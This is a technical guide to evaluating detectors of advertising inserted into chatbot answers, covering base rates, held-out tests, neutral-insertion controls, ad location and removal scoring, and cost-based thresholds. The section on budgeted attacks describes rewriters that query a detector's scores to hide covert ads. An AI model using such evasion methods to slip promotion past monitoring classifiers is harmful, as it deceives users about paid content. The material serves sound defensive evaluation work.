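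ModernBERT's result is less certain than it appears in the table, because it depends on only about ten false alarms. A 95% confidence interval for a count of ten runs from about 5 to 18, so at a base rate of 1% its precision could plausibly be between 0.70 and 0.90. A detector that raises no false alarms on n organic answers could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes at least 3,000 organic answers.

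### Fresh organic answers

All these figures are right only if the detector raises false alarms as rarely in use as it did on the reference set, which is doubtful. In the competition, the organisers' ModernBERT classifier wrongly flagged about 2% of the ordinary chatbot answers, but its false alarm rate on ad-free answers from the teams' own systems ranged from 0% to 50%. At a rate of 50%, its precision would be about 0.02 if 1% of the answers contained ads.

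The next step is to collect new organic answers from the systems the detector will monitor, but an outsider can't be sure that a commercial chatbot's answer is organic. A developer can get around this by also running an open-weight model on the same queries, with documents from an ordinary web search. Nobody can have paid the operator of that model, although the documents may still contain sales talk. Human annotators can check any commercial answers that the detector flags.

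The mixture of queries matters as much as the choice of model. Most queries in the Webis datasets are commercial, whereas people also ask chatbots about homework and headaches. Suppose that a detector wrongly flags 5% of organic answers to shopping questions and 0.2% of answers to other questions, that a tenth of all questions are about shopping, and that only answers to those contain ads, 8% of them (all invented figures). With a recall of 0.95, its precision on shopping questions is:

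0.08 × 0.95 / (0.08 × 0.95 + 0.92 × 0.05) ≈ 0.62

On questions that aren't about shopping, the detector's precision is 0 because every flag is a mistake. Its precision across both groups is 0.54, which doesn't describe either one. A developer who reports the groups separately may also notice that running the detector only on shopping questions is an easy improvement.

This test needs repeating whenever a chatbot gets a new model. Others can't repeat it from published scores alone, so it helps to keep the detector in a form they can run. According to Kiesel and colleagues, Touché's submission platform, TIRA, stores each submitted program unchanged and can run it later on new data in the same format.

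### Testing unfamiliar products, topics, models and styles

A random split of one dataset puts similar ads in both the training and test sets. To find out whether a detector can handle unfamiliar ads, the developer has to leave one kind of ad out of the training data and test on it.

| Kept out of training | Mistake it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Products and their advertisers | The detector remembers brand names |
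| A whole topic, such as vacations | It mistakes the topic's ordinary vocabulary for promotion |
| The models that insert the ads | It relies on one model's stock phrases |
| An advertising style | It finds only ads as loud as those it was trained on |

Holding out products may not be enough if one advertiser sells several of them, since the company's name could then appear in both the training and test sets. An original answer and its version with an ad also belong in the same set, because they share nearly all their text.

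Testing these separately shows which change lowers recall. With a single mixed test set, a developer would learn that recall had fallen but not whether to collect new topics or new styles. A developer also needs a combined test, because a weakness can appear only when two changes occur together. Heineking and colleagues changed the style and the inserting models both separately and together. The ModernBERT token classifier had no significant loss of recall when only the models changed, nor when the older models wrote in any of the four styles. It lost recall significantly only on covert ads from newer models.

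Adding the separate losses in recall doesn't reliably predict the combined loss. For MiniLM on covert-rational ads, the sum predicts a recall of 0.64, close to the measured 0.63. For the random forest, it predicts 0.27, but the measured recall was 0.43.

A stricter version of the style experiment would train a detector on three of the four styles and test it on the fourth, then repeat this for each style. This would show whether variety in the training data helps the detector handle a style the developer didn't think of. The developer should run each combination several times and report the spread as well as the average.

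### Neutral insertions as a control

High recall on every held-out group could still come from detecting that a second model has edited the answer. To separate editing from promotion, the developer can have the model that writes the ads also insert neutral sentences. For the cold brew answer, one might be "Coarsely ground beans are easier to strain than fine ones" (invented). Five versions of each answer make the comparison fairly complete:

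| Version of the answer | Flagged if the detector recognises promotion? | Flagged if it recognises a change of author? |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | No | No |
| One sentence reworded by the second model | No | Yes |
| Neutral sentence inserted by the second model | No | Yes |
| Ad inserted by the second model | Yes | Yes |
| Answer and ad written together by one model | Yes | No |

The reworded version also keeps the answer's length nearly constant, so it shows whether the extra sentence itself causes flags.

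The prompts for the neutral sentences should differ from the ad prompts only in their purpose. For covert-rational ads, Heineking and colleagues told the models to return the rest of the answer unchanged and not to begin the addition with "however", "many" or "such as", among other phrases. If the prompts for neutral sentences lacked these rules, the neutral sentences could open differently, and a detector might then separate the two groups by their first words.

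Suppose a detector flags 5 of 500 untouched answers, 60 of the same answers with a neutral sentence added, and 480 with an ad added (invented numbers). Its false-alarm rate rises from 1% to 12% with the neutral sentence. Because each answer appears in both versions, the paired test described for *TourMart* can check whether chance explains the difference. If 58 answers are flagged only with the neutral sentence and 3 only without it, chance is not a plausible explanation. Such a detector would be risky to use on a chatbot that has one model draft its answers and another polish them.

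A harder control names the product without praising it, for instance by giving the capacity of the Bird & Blend bottle. Such a sentence may be impossible to distinguish from a covert-rational ad, because the two differ only in what the prompt asked for. Annotators who don't know which prompt produced each sentence should therefore rate how promotional it seems. If they can't tell the ads from the controls, the developer has no reason to expect a detector to, and it would be unfair to count its flags on the controls as errors.

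### Attacks with a stated budget

The tests so far use ads that nobody adapted to the detector. For the next one, the developer has to play the advertiser and let a rewriter query the detector. A result such as "the detector caught 50% of the evasive ads" means little without the attacker's budget, since an advertiser with more attempts can usually hide more ads. Kim and colleagues let their rewriter choose from ten drafts by their exact scores. The report should give:

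- the number of drafts and queries per ad
- whether the rewriter saw scores or only a yes or no
- whether the attacker trained the rewriter, and on how many examples
- the model that wrote the drafts, with its settings

Reporting recall after 1, 10 and 100 drafts would be even more informative. If recall levels off, some ads are hard to hide however many drafts an advertiser tries, but if it keeps falling, the figure for ten drafts overstates how well the detector works against an advertiser who tries more.

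The evasion score is seriously flawed as the only measure of an attack, because a rewriter could get a nearly perfect score by leaving the ad out. The detector would correctly classify the answer as organic, but the scoring program would count it as a successfully hidden ad.

The competition had less extreme failures. Kiesel and colleagues read samples of the generated answers and found nine that contained the model's own planning, such as remarks on the best place for the ad. Both versions of one team's Mistral system failed to answer a question about real estate trends. An advertiser would not pay for any of these, or for the answers that attributed the product's qualities to something else.

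To score an attack fairly, the developer should first remove answers that don't promote the product. Suppose a rewriter produces 1,000 answers, of which the detector catches 700 and misses 300. Annotators find that 120 of the missed answers and 20 of the caught ones don't promote the product.

evasion score = 300 / 1,000 = 0.30

evasion score for working ads = (300 − 120) / (1,000 − 140) ≈ 0.21

working ads that evade the detector, per attempt = 180 / 1,000 = 0.18

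The second figure measures the detector's weakness, and the third is closer to what an advertiser gets for the effort.

Annotators needn't read all 1,000 answers, but they must weight their sample correctly. Kiesel and colleagues sampled up to 40 of the ads that their detector had missed and 10 that it had caught, which is a sensible way to study errors. The most evasive system had about 74 missed and 191 caught ads. In a sample of this size, each missed ad would represent about two missed ads, while each caught ad would represent about 19 caught ads, so one failed ad among the ten would noticeably change the estimate.

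Tests of whether an ad still works take very different amounts of effort. A program can search for the product's name. Readers can judge whether the answer is fluent and still deals with the question. To measure persuasion, the developer has to show the evasive ad to one random group and the ordinary ad to another, then compare how many people choose the product. If 30% chose it after the ordinary ad and 20% after the evasive one, detecting the difference would take about 293 people per group, by the same calculation as for the audit of brand mentions. Because the persuasion test needs so many people, it makes sense only for the rewriter that does best on the other checks.

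A report should give the false-alarm rate alongside the evasion score, because a rewriter's ads can also blend in when its ad-free answers sound promotional. Combining the two into F1 doesn't solve the problem. Kim and colleagues point out that their system would have ranked second instead of third if the organisers had used the detector's F1, with a lower F1 counting as better evasion. But the organisers' baseline would have come third by that measure, even though the detector caught nearly all of its ads, because false alarms on the web passages the baseline copied lowered the F1.

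### Scoring the location of an ad

A blocker that deletes ads also needs their exact position. To score this, Heineking and colleagues counted each labelled part of an ad (the product, the advertiser or other ad wording) as found only if the detector tagged all of its tokens correctly and did not extend the tag beyond them.

| Ads in the test set | ModernBERT, whole answer (F1) | ModernBERT, exact parts (F1) | BERT, exact parts (F1) |
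|---|---|---|---|
| Reference set | 0.997 | 0.798 | 0.726 |
| Newer models, original prompts | 0.996 | 0.750 | 0.677 |
| Older models, covert-rational | 0.995 | 0.694 | 0.620 |
| Newer models, covert-rational | 0.992 | 0.691 | 0.595 |

ModernBERT still recognised nearly all the answers from newer models that contained covert-rational ads, but its F1 for identifying the exact advertising parts fell from 0.798 to 0.691. Most of this drop also occurred with older models, so the ad style seems to matter more than the model that wrote the answer. Users would not know about the drop if a developer reported only the whole-answer score.

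The strict rule exaggerates small mistakes, though. If the detector tags "Brew Tea Bottle" instead of "Cold Brew Tea Bottle", it gets no credit for the three correct words. The score also doesn't distinguish between a missing word and a missing sentence. For the 2026 competition, Touché chose a more forgiving measure, an adapted F1 based on the overlap between the marked and labelled stretches of text. A simple version counts characters:

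F1 = 2 × characters both marked and labelled / (characters marked + characters labelled)

The cold brew answer has three labelled stretches, at characters 1,092 to 1,155, 1,157 to 1,311 and 1,312 to 1,485. They are 63, 154 and 173 characters long, or 390 in total. The table compares four imaginary detectors.

| Text marked | Characters marked | Of these, labelled | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
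| The last sentence only | 173 | 173 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Everything from 1,157 to the end | 328 | 327 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Everything from 977 to the end | 508 | 390 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| The whole ad except the advertiser's name at the end | 370 | 370 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

The first row shows that location needs a trivial baseline too, since a program that always marks the last sentence scores 0.61 here. In the second row, the blocker would delete the praise but leave the ad's opening question about cold brew on the go, with no follow-up. The third detector marks the harmless sentence before the ad as well as the ad itself. It scores lower than the second, even though the user would see no advertising and lose only a polite ending.

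The detector in the last row has the highest score, yet a blocker using it would leave "Bird & Blend Tea Co." by itself at the end of the answer. Character overlap counts every character equally, but a brand name matters more to an advertiser than the words around it. Developers should therefore also report how often the product's or advertiser's name remains in the answer after blocking.

Testers should average the score over answers instead of pooling all the characters. The strawberry ad in Touché's example, "a gourmet treat from Choc on Choc", is only 33 characters long, so pooling would give the cold brew ad about twelve times as much weight.

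The location task includes only answers that contain ads. A developer also has to run the detector on answers without ads and measure how much text it marks, because a blocker would delete that text too.

### Testing the answer after removal

Removing an ad can go wrong even when the detector has located it exactly. For the cold brew answer, Touché's sample solution deletes the three labelled stretches, and the remaining text ends naturally. The strawberry ad is harder to remove because it sits in the middle of the sentence that answers the question. Deleting the whole sentence would remove 33 characters of advertising and 85 of useful text, including the statement that the strawberries are a popular dessert. Deleting only the labelled words would leave two commas in a row, so a small repair is needed to get "Chocolate covered strawberries are indeed a popular dessert for special occasions".

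For longer or more entangled ads, a language model could rewrite the passage. On the related problem of hallucinations, *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compared deletion with rewriting for 3,014 claims that a checking program had marked for repair in 916 answers. Deleting all the claims left 64.3% of the text on average. When a language model could rewrite them, with wording from the sources as a fallback, 80.1% remained. Only 913 of the model's 1,686 proposed rewrites passed the final check, so an ad blocker that rewrites text would also need to check its rewrites.

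Keeping more text isn't necessarily better for ad removal, because some of it may be the ad in milder words. If the ads were inserted into existing answers, the developer can measure this by comparing the rewritten answers with the originals. The developer should report the share of the original text that survived, the share of answers that still promote the product, and the number of new claims the rewriter added.

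It would be a mistake to rely only on a detector to check whether the promotion is gone. A rewriter developed against a detector's score may learn to hide the ad instead of removing it, as the competition's ad writers did. Human readers who know which product to look for are a safer test.

In the 2026 competition, Touché planned to score the rewritten answers for fluency, relevance to the query and correctness. Human annotators would score them from 0 to 2, and a language model from 0 to 1. There is no separate criterion for leftover promotion, although annotators might count it under correctness. A developer who adopts these criteria should add one, because an unchanged answer that still contains its ad could score high on fluency and relevance.

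The programme for Touché's meeting in Jena includes an overview of the advertising task and a paper on removing ads, *Code-Doctors at Touché* (Siddiqui, Alam and colleagues, 2026), which also covers identifying arguments across domains. No team paper listed for the task mentions locating ads in its title. The programme contains no scores, so it can't show how well any team located or removed ads.

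High scores on the separate tasks would not guarantee a good ad blocker. Touché gives the removal programs the ad's correct position, so their scores don't reflect a detector's mistakes. As an invented example, suppose that a blocker recognises 99% of the answers with ads, marks the complete ad in 80% of those, and cleanly removes 90% of the ads it marked completely. It would then give the user a clean answer in only 0.99 × 0.80 × 0.90 ≈ 71% of the cases with ads. Developers should measure this overall rate by running the whole blocker on raw answers, and should include answers without ads to check that it leaves them unchanged.

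### Choosing a threshold by the cost of mistakes

The same detector can suit one purpose and be useless for another, because missed ads and false alarms fall on different people. If p is the probability that an answer contains an ad, flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × A, where A is the cost of a false alarm. Leaving it alone has an expected cost of p × B, where B is the cost of a missed ad. Flagging is the better choice when:

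p > A / (A + B)

When a blocker only highlights suspicious text, a false alarm is a minor distraction. If a missed ad is twice as bad as a false alarm, the blocker should highlight text when the probability that it is an ad exceeds 1/3. When a blocker deletes the text, the reader may lose good advice without knowing it. If a false alarm is then four times as bad as a missed ad, the threshold rises to 0.8.

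These thresholds apply to true probabilities, and a detector's scores usually reflect the share of ads in its training data. In the 2025 training set, there are 10,311 answers with ads and 22,416 without, so the odds of an ad are 0.46. At a base rate of 1%, they are 1/99, or about 0.0101. Suppose that a detector's score of 0.90 was accurate for the training mixture. Those are odds of 9 to 1, and the correction is:

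new odds = 9 × 0.0101 / 0.46 ≈ 0.198

new probability = 0.198 / 1.198 ≈ 0.17

An answer with a score of 0.90 is therefore probably organic, and neither of the two blockers above should flag it. This calculation assumes that ads and organic answers each look the same as they did in training. Heineking and colleagues chose the thresholds of their random forest and SVM by F1 on validation data in which 31% of the answers had ads, so both thresholds are probably too low for a service where ads are rare. Whatever rule developers use, they should choose the threshold on validation data, without using the test answers.

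False alarms can harm honest sellers in ways the reader may not notice. If a chatbot recommends a coffee maker on its merits and a blocker deletes the recommendation, the manufacturer loses a customer. Kim and colleagues warn that false alarms could put legitimate providers at a disadvantage. These errors are unlikely to be spread evenly, because detectors react to particular words. A detector with an overall false-alarm rate of 1% could have a rate of 30% for a company whose product descriptions resemble the training ads. A developer should therefore calculate the rate for each frequently mentioned brand and give sellers a way to report mistakes. If the detector is used to delete text, this unequal treatment is a good reason to set the threshold higher than readers alone would want.

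An auditor looking for text to examine more closely can use a low threshold and have people read everything the detector flags. An auditor who wants to accuse a company of hiding ads needs a much higher one. If a false accusation is 99 times as bad as a missed ad, the threshold is a probability of 0.99. Even then, a flag shows only that the text resembles promotion.

An auditor who only wants to estimate how common ads are doesn't need to decide about individual answers at all. The flagged share contains false alarms and lacks the missed ads, but both are correctable:

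share with ads = (share flagged − F) / (R − F)

If MiniLM flagged 2% of a chatbot's answers, the estimated share containing ads would be (0.020 − 0.0102) / (0.938 − 0.0102) ≈ 1.1%. If its false-alarm rate on that chatbot's ad-free answers were 2% instead of 1%, the estimate would be zero.
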